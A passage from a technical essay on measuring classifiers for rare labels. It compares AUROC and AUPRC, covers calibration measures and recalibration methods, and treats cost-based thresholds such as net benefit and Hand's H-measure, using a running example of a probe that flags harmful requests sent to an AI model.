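The second column averages 1/6, so the AUROC is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. The last column averages 0.283. Multiplying that by 0.6, the fraction of requests that are benign, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.830, the average precision found earlier.

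Apart from a fixed factor for prevalence, AUPRC differs from AUROC only in dividing the FPR by the share of examples flagged. That share is tiny at high thresholds, so AUPRC weights false positives there very heavily. For the example probe and traffic, the weight on the FPR is about 44 times as large at 12% recall as at 57% recall.

The second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. McDermott and colleagues call it a mistake when a negative stands directly above a positive, and they correct it by swapping the two. The ten-case list has two such mistakes:

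| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| As scored | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| After swapping the requests at 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| After swapping the requests at 0.55 and 0.40 | 0.875 | 0.854 |

Each swap corrects one of the 24 pairs, so each raises AUROC by 1/24. The upper swap raises average precision by 0.063, and the lower one raises it by 0.024.

Correcting the upper of two mistakes raises AUPRC more than correcting the lower one, as long as precision is no higher at the lower mistake than at the upper one. Useful classifiers mostly meet this condition, because their positives are concentrated at the top. McDermott and colleagues state that the upper correction always gains more, which is slightly too strong. Suppose a list runs, from the top, four benign requests, four harmful, one benign, one harmful. Correcting the upper mistake raises the precision at the first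 harmful request from 1/5 to 1/4, but correcting the lower one raises the precision at the last harmful request by more, from 5/10 to 5/9.

If the theorem holds in ordinary cases, we can't choose between AUROC and AUPRC on rarity alone. The choice depends on which errors matter for the intended use. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models before anyone knows how they will be used, and for screening where a missed case does great harm. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are expensive and only the top of the list will be pursued, as when chemists pick a few molecules for expensive trials. They also dismiss the complaint that AUROCs look misleadingly high on imbalanced data, because a measure used to compare models has to increase with the right improvements, however high its values are.

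### Groups with different prevalence

When groups in a population have different prevalences, a calibrated model rarely gives high scores to members of a low-prevalence group. Because AUPRC emphasizes high scores, most of the mistakes it rewards correcting are in the other group. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated for one group and that group's prevalence approaches zero, the correction that most improves AUPRC is almost surely within the other group.

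They then simulated model selection with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, starting from an AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake improved the chosen measure most. In a second, more realistic experiment they generated 15 random reshufflings of nearby scores at each step and kept the best. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by AUPRC favoured the high-prevalence group, and in the second experiment the AUROC of the low-prevalence group fell.

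The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained decision-tree models on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, law school and hospital records, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether models with a higher AUPRC also had a larger AUROC gap in favour of the high-prevalence group, and whether this link was stronger than the one between overall AUROC and the gap. AUPRC favoured the high-prevalence group where the prevalences differed more, but results were mixed where they were similar. The effect grew with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002), but this correlation is based on only eight points, one for each combination of dataset and attribute. None of the real prevalence ratios came near the five to one used in the simulation.

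A monitor for misuse could have the same problem. If harmful requests are more common in one language than in another, selecting probes by overall AUPRC may favour a probe that does better in the first language and worse in the second. Computing recall separately for each language would reveal this difference.

### How the belief spread

McDermott and colleagues also used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC when classes are imbalanced, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Papers most often misattributed the claim to Davis and Goadrich, whom 144 cited for it. Davis and Goadrich argued that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative than the ROC curve, but not that the area under it is a better basis for choosing a model.

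Some researchers still hold this belief. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced classification, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it and adds that abundant normal samples may dominate the AUROC. The number of normal samples alone can't do this, because duplicating every normal sample leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes choosing a classification probe by its AUPRC on validation data because many abnormalities are rare. According to McDermott and colleagues' analysis, this favours probes that are right about the most obvious cases.

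### What the area adds to the three rates

At any threshold, precision can be calculated from TPR, FPR and prevalence. Davis and Goadrich prove that, for a given test set, the ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information, since both represent the same confusion matrices (except at thresholds with no true positives). They also prove that if one classifier's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same holds for their precision-recall curves. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two classifiers differently only if the ROC curves cross.

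When the curves do cross, AUROC and AUPRC can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. In another of Davis and Goadrich's examples, again with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first ranks more than half of the positives very high and does badly on the rest, so it is the better choice for a user who can check only a couple of dozen cases.

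So AUPRC adds a weighting of the thresholds, and the prevalence of the test set determines how steep that weighting is. For the example probe in the example traffic, nearly half of the AUPRC of 0.18 comes from the first 12% of recall. The 43% of harmful requests that the probe misses at a 1% FPR account for only about 5% of it. On a balanced test set, the same probe has high precision almost everywhere, so the weighting is nearly flat and AUPRC loses the emphasis on the top of the ranking that was the reason for using it. Using a balanced set can also change which model is chosen. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a comparison of methods that predict missing connections in networks, warns that conclusions from balanced test sets may be wrong because methods can behave differently under realistic imbalance.

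AUROC also applies a weighting, because it counts every positive equally. McDermott and colleagues' argument for equal weights assumes that nobody knows how the classifier will be used. An operator who knows that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that her reviewers can read 10,000 requests per million, can ignore most of the curve. Their advice to prefer AUROC when misses are serious also has a limit, because a low threshold helps only if someone can handle the flagged requests. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation, neither AUROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve identifies the better classifier at 90% recall, but comparing the classifiers' false positives at that recall does.

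Some researchers therefore fix one rate and report the other. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) maximises recall under a limit on the share of detections that are false. It rejects both areas because its users need that limit and neither area imposes it. For the example probe in the example traffic, a limit of 50% gives a recall of 12%. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) fixed recall instead in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*. They ran a competition to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus, resampled the test set to 100 normal images per cancerous one, and reported precision at 90% recall alongside the two areas. Several of the 11 teams separated the classes well overall, but precision remained low for most.

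### From a balanced test set to real traffic

Because TPR and FPR don't depend on the class ratio, an evaluator can project precision from a balanced test to any prevalence. Suppose she tests the example probe on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests at the threshold of 2.33. It flags 569 and 10, for a precision of 98.3% and odds of 57 to 1. Dividing the odds by 999 gives the precision in the example traffic, 5.4%. If the test set isn't balanced, she first divides by its own odds:

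odds among flagged cases in traffic = odds among flagged cases in the test × (traffic odds / test odds)

Tyagi and Heimersheim report recall at a 1% FPR, so a reader can calculate their probes' precision at that threshold for any base rate. An AUROC alone is not enough for this, because many pairs of recall and FPR are compatible with the same AUROC.

The same projection works for the whole precision-recall curve if each benign request in the balanced test is counted 999 times. Precision at each threshold becomes TP/(TP + 999 × FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of harmful and benign requests flagged in the test. Averaging this precision over the harmful requests, with the threshold set at each one's score, estimates the AUPRC in traffic.

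In the cancer competition, one team's AUROC was almost the same on two evaluations, 0.832 and 0.820, but its precision at 90% recall was 1.5% on the first and 16.3% on the second. If the second evaluation used the complete test set, where 12% of the images show cancer, the formula converts its 16.3% to 1.4% at one cancerous image per hundred normal ones. That is close to the 1.5% on the first evaluation, so a difference in prevalence could account for nearly all of the gap.

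The projection is valid only under label shift. It also needs an estimate of prevalence, and when positives are rare, an error in that estimate changes the projected precision almost proportionally. If two requests in a thousand are harmful instead of one, precision at the 2.33 threshold is 10.2% instead of 5.4%.

Sampling error in the FPR matters just as much. Ten false positives among 1,000 benign requests are compatible with a true FPR from about 0.5% to 1.8% (a 95% interval). Even if the TPR and prevalence are exactly right, the projected precision lies between 3% and 11%. At the threshold of 3.67, the same test would probably produce no false positives and a measured precision of 100%. That result would be compatible with a true FPR as high as 0.3%, which would mean a precision of 4% in traffic. The actual precision in traffic at this threshold is 50%. The evaluator would need more than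 80,000 benign requests to expect even ten false positives there.

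## The case for calibrated probabilities

At a threshold of 2.33, the example probe's precision in the example traffic is 5.4%, which is an average over all flagged requests. A request that scores exactly 2.33 has only a 1.5% chance of being harmful, while one that scores 4 has a 49% chance. A reviewer deciding what to do about a single request needs the probability for that request. A calibrated classifier provides it, because its probabilities match the observed frequencies.

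Researchers who build clinical prediction models have argued most strongly for calibrated probabilities, because doctors and patients act on the stated risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using results from two million British patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

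### Reading a reliability diagram

Suppose a probe outputs only four values, and it scores 1,000 requests in a review queue where one in five is harmful:

| Stated probability | Requests | Harmful | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 30% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the predicted probability. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. All four of this probe's points lie below the diagonal, so its probabilities are too high throughout. Points above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end would mean the probabilities were too extreme.

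Most classifiers give nearly every case a different value, so evaluators group the predictions into bins and plot one point per bin. The resulting diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew the diagram for one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and the three versions look drastically different.

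### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. When a request is given a 90% probability of being harmful, the squared difference is 0.01 if it is harmful and 0.81 if it is benign. The squared differences for the 1,000 requests in the table add up to 107, so the Brier score is 0.107.

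Log loss is the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises in training, averaged here over test cases. With natural logarithms, a harmful request given a 90% probability of being harmful has a loss of 0.105, while a benign request given the same probability has a loss of 2.30. The loss has no upper limit, and a single positive given a probability of zero makes the average infinite.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the true probability. If an event has a chance q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier penalty is

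(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p = q. If an event has a 20% chance, a forecast of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16, and a forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.17. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not a proper score. For any event with a chance below one half, its expected value is lowest when the forecast is zero, so on a rare label it would reward a probe for giving every request a zero probability of being harmful.

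The second term, q(1 − q), remains even for a perfect forecaster, so Brier scores from different populations are weak evidence of which model is better. In simulations from *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025), the true probabilities scored 0.168 in one population. In another, where more outcomes were nearly certain, probabilities that were 10 percentage points too high scored better, at 0.064.

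### Murphy's decomposition

Allan Murphy, the historian of Finley's tornado forecasts, showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so despite its name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between the observed frequency in each group and the overall prevalence. It is high when the classifier separates groups with very different risks. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, and the classifier can't affect it. For the four-value probe, weighting each group by its share of the requests gives:

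| Stated probability | Share of requests | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.0015 | 0.0135 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.0360 |
| Total | 1 | 0.0055 | 0.0585 |

The uncertainty term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.0055 − 0.0585 + 0.16 = 0.107, as before. If the developer replaces the four stated values with the observed frequencies, the reliability term falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.1015. The resolution and the AUROC of 0.847 stay the same.

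Murphy's formula is exact only when the classifier gives a limited number of distinct values. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, use a version without bins. They recalibrate the forecasts and count the improvement in the score as miscalibration. The recalibrated forecasts' advantage over a constant forecast at the prevalence is discrimination. They applied this to forecasts of solar flares, where the uncertainty term was 0.211:

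| Source of forecasts | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Korean forecasts have the better Brier score, although the Dublin forecasts are better at telling flare days from other days. If both were recalibrated, the Dublin forecasts would have the better score, 0.159 against 0.177. These values are somewhat optimistic because the researchers fitted the recalibration to the same days on which they scored it. Even so, someone choosing between the two should compare calibration and discrimination separately as well as the total score, because miscalibration is usually much easier to fix than poor discrimination.

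### What AUROC and calibration each miss

Changing a model's probabilities doesn't affect its AUROC if the cases stay in the same order. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 patients. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no patient would then reach the 10% threshold at which surgeons often choose the more extensive operation.

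Calibration does not measure how well a classifier ranks harmful requests above benign ones. The constant forecast of 0.1% for the example traffic is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because all the requests are tied. The table below compares it with three other forecasts on the same traffic. The last row is the example probe with the probabilities it would learn from equal numbers of harmful and benign requests.

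| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Skill score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every request | 0.5 | 0.001000 | −0.001 | Infinite |
| 0.1% for every request | 0.5 | 0.000999 | 0 | 0.0079 |
| Example probe, calibrated | 0.961 | 0.000891 | 0.108 | 0.0049 |
| Example probe, balanced training | 0.961 | 0.0767 | −76 | 0.25 |

A Brier score of 0.000999 looks excellent, but it takes no skill to get it. A constant forecast at prevalence π always scores π(1 − π), which is tiny when the label is rare. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that the Brier score therefore tends to favour naive systems on imbalanced data. The Brier skill score, also known as the scaled Brier score, corrects for this:

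skill score = 1 − Brier score / π(1 − π)

The Brier skill score is 0 for a constant forecast of the base rate, 1 for a forecaster who gives 100% to every positive and 0% to every negative, and negative for any forecast worse than the constant one. The calibrated example probe has an AUROC of 0.961 but a skill score of only 0.108, because it can rarely assign a high probability that a request is harmful. It gives harmful requests an average probability of 10.9%. The probe with balanced training ranks requests equally well, but its Brier score is 77 times that of the constant forecast.

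The Brier scores in the first two rows of the table differ by only a millionth, although the first forecaster gives every harmful request a probability of zero. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and finds that a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. He regards the zero forecast as a failure and 1 in 400 as a reasonable attempt at a small probability, and concludes that forecasters should replace the Brier score with a score based on likelihood, such as log loss. But the economist Reinhard Selten, in a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that log loss rests on a value judgement too. It gives great weight to small differences between small probabilities, which he found unacceptable.

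The Brier score and log loss are both weighted averages of the losses at every possible probability cut-off. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally, while log loss gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. In the example traffic, an operator who wants to catch two-thirds of the harmful requests has to flag everything above about 0.8%, and only 1% of the Brier score's weight lies on cut-offs below 1%. Selten's objection is therefore much weaker for rare labels. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) raises a related concern that scores which average over the whole range of forecasts may underweight the rare, extreme cases. The practical drawback of log loss is that it is unstable. A single mislabelled request can dominate it, and *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) found that it varied much more than the Brier score when some methods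 made extreme predictions.

### Calibration error when positives are rare

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a reliability diagram in one number. It is the average absolute gap between a bin's mean prediction and its observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. For the four-value probe it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

ECE is misleading on rare labels because it weights each bin by its number of cases. With ten bins of equal width, 99.9% of the example traffic falls in the lowest bin, below 10%. The calibrated example probe gives a higher probability to only about 1,125 requests per million, of which 263 are harmful. If a software fault gave all 1,125 a probability of 90%, the stated risk would be on average 67 percentage points too high for the requests a reviewer is most likely to see, but the ECE would still be below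 0.1 percentage points. ECE does detect errors that affect most of the traffic. For example, the probe with balanced training gives an average probability of 15.4% where the prevalence is 0.1%, and its ECE is about 15 percentage points.

The upper bins are also nearly empty. A random test sample of 10,000 requests would contain about 11 with a predicted probability above 10%, about three of them harmful, spread over nine bins. With so few requests per bin, chance alone produces large gaps between the predicted and actual rates of harm. Even if a perfectly calibrated probe gives 10% to each of 20 requests, the actual rate will differ from 10% by an average of 5 percentage points. ECE uses absolute values, so these gaps add up instead of cancelling, which biases ECE upward. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models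 and can lead researchers to choose the wrong recalibration method.

The same paper recommends bins that hold equal numbers of cases, which gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. With rare labels, however, these bins can group very different predictions together. If the evaluator sorts the 10,000 requests into ten equal groups by prediction, the top group holds about nine of the ten harmful requests, but its predictions run from 0.1% to perhaps 50%. The group's average prediction and observed frequency are both about 0.9%, but this match doesn't show whether the highest predictions are accurate. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. If half the requests in a bin get a prediction of 2% when the true rate is 8%, and the other half get 8% when the true rate is 2%, the bin's error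 is zero. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived the number of bins that minimises their bound on the bias, but no choice of bins can make up for a lack of positives.

Other estimators don't use fixed bins. The integrated calibration index fits a smooth curve to the outcomes and averages its distance from the diagonal over all cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2020) instead fit a step curve that never decreases, using the data to place the steps. *V-ECE* (2026) interprets binned ECE as one crude way of fitting such a curve, and shows that the estimate of the average absolute error is unbiased if the fitted curve correctly identifies which probabilities are too high and which are too low. Removing the bins makes the result less arbitrary, but an average over all requests still gives very little weight to the few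 with the highest predicted probabilities. In *TCE*, Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) address the scale of the measure by using a statistical test to judge how far predictions differ from observed frequencies. They report that the scale stays consistent under class imbalance.

Another approach is to check only whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall and whether they are too extreme. The evaluator fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the stated probabilities, ln(p/(1 − p)). The coefficient on the log-odds is the calibration slope. It should be 1, and a lower value means that the probabilities are too extreme. The calibration intercept is the constant fitted with the slope fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means that the probabilities are too high overall. The example probe with balanced training has a slope of 1 and an intercept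 of −6.9, so its only calibration error is a constant shift in log-odds.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that had both faults when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04, so the odds of disease were on average about a third of the odds the model gave, and the slope was 0.63. The intercept and slope are practical for small samples because they use all the positives at once, but both can have ideal values even when the reliability curve bends away from the diagonal.

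The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 positives and 200 negatives for a full calibration curve. In the example traffic, an evaluator would have to label 200,000 random requests to find 200 harmful ones. Collecting harmful requests separately requires less labeling, but the evaluator then has to weight the cases to match the real prevalence before measuring calibration.

### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

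Recalibration fits a function that maps the classifier's scores to better probabilities. The developer needs labelled cases that she did not use for training, because, as *Getting More Out of Small Data Sets* points out, using the same data for training and recalibration can bias the calibration. Setting positives aside leaves fewer for training, which is a serious drawback when there are few to begin with.

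**Platt scaling** fits a logistic curve with two parameters, p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b·s)), to the scores s. As long as b is positive, the ranking and the AUROC do not change. For the example probe, a curve fitted to 100 harmful requests and plentiful benign ones would give a request with a true probability of 50% an estimate between about 39% and 61% (a 95% range). With 25 harmful requests, the range would be 29% to 71%. These figures assume that the true curve is logistic, which holds for the example probe but may not hold for a real one.

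Van Calster and colleagues applied nearly the same method to ADNEX, which had underestimated the risk, since 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. After recalibration, the Brier score and log loss improved and the AUROC did not change. More patients exceeded the 10% cut-off, so the model found more cancers and raised more false alarms. Accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, became markedly worse at that cut-off, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the better probabilities.

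**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single positive parameter, T, so it also preserves the ranking. The developer chooses the T that maximises the likelihood of held-out data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest of the methods it compared and often the most effective. It works well on overconfident networks, because a T above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 50%. But it can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other, and it leaves a probability of exactly 50% unchanged. The probe with balanced training gives 50% to a request that scores 1.25, whatever the temperature, although only 0.1% of such requests in the example traffic are harmful. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct this error, which is the one rare labels most often cause, although it needs the fewest positives of the three methods.

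**Isotonic regression** assumes only that higher scores never mean lower risk. The usual algorithm lists the cases from lowest score to highest and starts by giving each positive a value of 1 and each negative a value of 0. Wherever a higher value comes before a lower one, it replaces both with their average, and it continues until the values never decrease. The ten-case list from the discussion of the ROC curve becomes:

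| Original scores | Outcomes | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | Three benign | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 | One harmful, two benign | 1/3 |
| 0.70, 0.80 | One harmful, one benign | 1/2 |
| 0.90, 0.95 | Two harmful | 1 |

The order never reverses, but some cases are now tied. Three pairs that the probe had ordered wrongly now count as half right, which raises the AUROC on these ten requests from 0.833 to 0.896. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that, in general, the new ROC curve is the smallest concave curve that lies on or above the old one. The gain is partly an illusion, because the algorithm used the outcomes.

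The table also shows how isotonic regression overfits. It assigns a probability of 100% based on two requests, and if the next request that scores 0.92 is benign, the log loss is infinite. Each step in the fitted function needs enough requests of its own. In the example traffic, only about 85 requests per million have a true probability between 40% and 60%. To estimate the frequency in that range to within 10 percentage points, the developer would need about 96 such requests, which would take a random sample with more than 1,000 harmful requests. Platt scaling gets about the same precision from a sample with 100 harmful requests, because it fits its curve to all the requests at once.

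### Fixed thresholds and changing decisions

An operator who sends the 10,000 highest-scoring requests per million to reviewers gets the same 10,000 whether the probe is calibrated or not. Defenders of ranking measures can make the same argument about the two heart-disease models. NICE Framingham selected too many men because doctors would take its predicted risk of 20% literally. If they had instead treated the 110 men per 1,000 with the highest scores, the two models would probably have done about equally well. Van Calster and colleagues themselves note that changes to the scores that preserve the ranking make no difference if the evaluator chooses the threshold that minimises expected loss on the data.

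This reply is correct for a fixed flagging rule, which many monitors use, but it applies less well to decisions that nobody planned for. According to Jewson, users who can specify the decision in advance can judge forecasts by the decisions that follow, while other users need probabilities that are good in general. Suppose an operator starts by reviewing flagged requests and later wants to suspend accounts automatically when harm is more likely than not. She can set the new rule at 50% if she has calibrated probabilities, but if she has only raw scores, she needs a new labelled sample to find out that the example probe's threshold should be 4.01.

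Calibrated probabilities also let the operator estimate how many harmful requests the monitor misses without reading the unflagged requests. At a threshold of 2.33, the probabilities of the unflagged requests in the example traffic add up to 431, which is the expected number of harmful requests among them. The outputs of the probe with balanced training add up to about 154,000 harmful requests per million, when the true number is 1,000. The accuracy of the estimate from calibrated probabilities depends on calibration at low scores, which the operator has to check on live traffic because a change in prevalence alone can make the probabilities miscalibrated.

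Clinical researchers want studies to report calibration alongside the AUROC. The final version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four things as essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of the probabilities in each outcome group. They complain that many studies report only the AUROC. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, reports that medical prediction studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

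In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Menon, Jiang and colleagues first train a model to rank well, then use isotonic regression to turn its scores into probabilities. A developer can do the same with a probe if she has enough positives for the second step. The ranking has to come first because none of the three recalibration methods can move a harmful request above a benign one with a higher score.

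## The case for judging the decision by its costs

A reviewer can use a calibrated probability to judge how likely a request is to be harmful. To decide how high that probability must be before she acts, she also needs to know how much harm a missed harmful request does compared with a false alarm. Advocates of the cost-based view want evaluators to state these harms and judge a classifier by the harm its decisions cause.

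### The cost-based cut-off

Let a false alarm cost C_FP and a miss cost C_FN, and suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, which maximises accuracy. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for doctors, who weigh the benefit of treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one. Handling a correctly flagged request also takes a reviewer's time, so C_FN should be the harm of a miss minus the cost of that work.

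Prevalence does not appear in the rule because a calibrated p already includes it. It reappears when the operator works with raw scores. She should then flag a request if its score is sufficiently more common among harmful requests than among benign ones:

density among harmful / density among benign > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

For the example probe, the left side is e^(2.5s − 3.125) at a score of s. With a cost ratio of 100 to 1, the right side is 9.99 in the example traffic, which gives a threshold of 2.17. Other cost ratios give:

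| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Probability cut-off | Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.01 | 6.5% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 3.09 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.17 | 63% | 1.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1.25 | 89% | 10.6% |

The probe with balanced training gives 50% at a score of 1.25, so a developer who flags everything above 50% on that probe is acting as if a miss cost 999 times as much as a false alarm, probably without intending to. If the true ratio is 100, the results per million requests are:

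| Rule | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Threshold 1.25 | 106 | 105,544 | 116,100 |
| Threshold 2.17 | 371 | 14,964 | 52,100 |
| Threshold 4.01 | 935 | 30 | 93,500 |
| Flag nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

At a threshold of 1.25, the probe does more harm than good, although it catches 89% of the harmful requests.

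Few operators can say what a miss costs, but a rough figure is often good enough. If the operator sets the threshold for a cost ratio of 100 and the true ratio is 300, her total cost is 17% higher than it could have been. If the true ratio is 30, it is 25% higher. An error by a factor of ten can raise the total much more, by 83% if the true ratio is 1,000.

The harm from an error can also differ between requests. Missing a request for help with a biological weapon is worse than missing one for help with petty fraud, so an operator with calibrated probabilities could use a lower cut-off for requests about biological weapons.

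### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin turned the cost-based cut-off into a measure of performance in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives their formula, which in the notation used here is

net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × w

where w is the odds at the probability cut-off, equal to C_FP / C_FN. As *Decision curve analysis* explains, the cut-off has two roles. It determines which cases the classifier flags and how heavily each false positive counts.

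With a cut-off of about 1%, w is 0.01. The example probe flags 629 harmful and 14,964 benign requests per million, so its net benefit is 0.000629 − 0.000150, or about 0.00048 per request. This is as good as catching 479 harmful requests per million with no false alarms. Flagging nothing would give a net benefit of 0, and flagging everything would give about −0.009.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the cut-off for a classifier and for these two default policies. The table gives four points on each curve, in harmful requests per million:

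| Cut-off | Example probe, calibrated | Example probe, balanced training | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | −104,600 | −998,000 |
| 9.1% | 178 | −36,100 | −98,900 |
| 1.0% | 479 | −6,200 | −8,990 |
| 0.1% | 789 | 65 | 0 |

The version with balanced training does badly only because its probabilities are far too high. At a cut-off of 1%, it flags 72% of the benign requests. Miscalibration therefore lowers net benefit only where it changes a decision.

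Net benefit is useful when one model ranks better and another is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict prostate cancer on biopsy. The Sunnybrook model had an AUROC of 0.67 and the PCPT model 0.61, but Sunnybrook's probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from either fact which model leads to better decisions, whereas net benefit measures both models on one scale.

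The idea is much older than 2006. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to Peirce, who also proposed TPR minus FPR as a measure of forecasts like Finley's. Peirce's formula adds a profit for each true positive and subtracts a loss for each false positive. By this formula, Finley's forecasts, with 28 correct warnings and 72 false ones, were better than no warnings if missing a tornado was more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times as bad as a false warning. They were better than a permanent warning if it was less than about 117 times as bad. Gilbert's forecaster who never predicts a tornado has higher accuracy than Finley only because accuracy weights the two errors equally.

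Peirce's formula still requires a profit and a loss, which the same paper says are unknown and impossible to measure in most applications. Researchers usually avoid the problem by reporting results for a range of cut-offs at which someone might reasonably act. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* does this for a complication that affects 0.8% to 3.5% of patients. The researchers recalibrated their best model, then calculated net benefit at cut-offs of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. They reasoned that the cut-off should be higher than the usual bleeding rate but low enough that doing nothing would still be reasonable. Their range implies that missing a haemorrhage is between 4 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention.

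### Hand's objection to AUROC

If nobody knows the costs when a classifier is tested, an evaluator can average the classifier's losses over many possible cost ratios. Hand (2009) showed in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUROC can be read as such an average, with weights that depend on the classifier.

His argument starts by scaling the costs so that they add up to 1. A false alarm then costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. For each c, the operator chooses the threshold with the lowest loss. The evaluator averages these minimum losses over all values of c, giving some values more weight than others. If the weights follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores, the result is

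average minimum loss = 2π(1 − π) × (1 − AUROC)

When a classifier is calibrated, the best probability cut-off is c, so the weight on each value of c is how often the classifier outputs that probability.

For the example probe, half of the requests in the example traffic have a probability below 0.0044%, so half of the weight in its AUROC falls on cost ratios at which a miss is worse than about 23,000 false alarms. Only 1.6% falls on ratios of 100 or less. For a weaker probe, with a mean of 1.5 for harmful requests and an AUROC of 0.86, half of the weight falls on ratios above about 3,100. On this reading, an evaluator who compares the two AUROCs assumes that a miss is much more serious when the better probe makes it.

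Hand considers this nonsensical because the relative severity of the two errors depends on the problem, not on the choice of classifier. He compares it to measuring two people with different rulers.

### The H-measure

Hand's alternative uses the same weights for every classifier. His H-measure is

H = 1 − L / L_max

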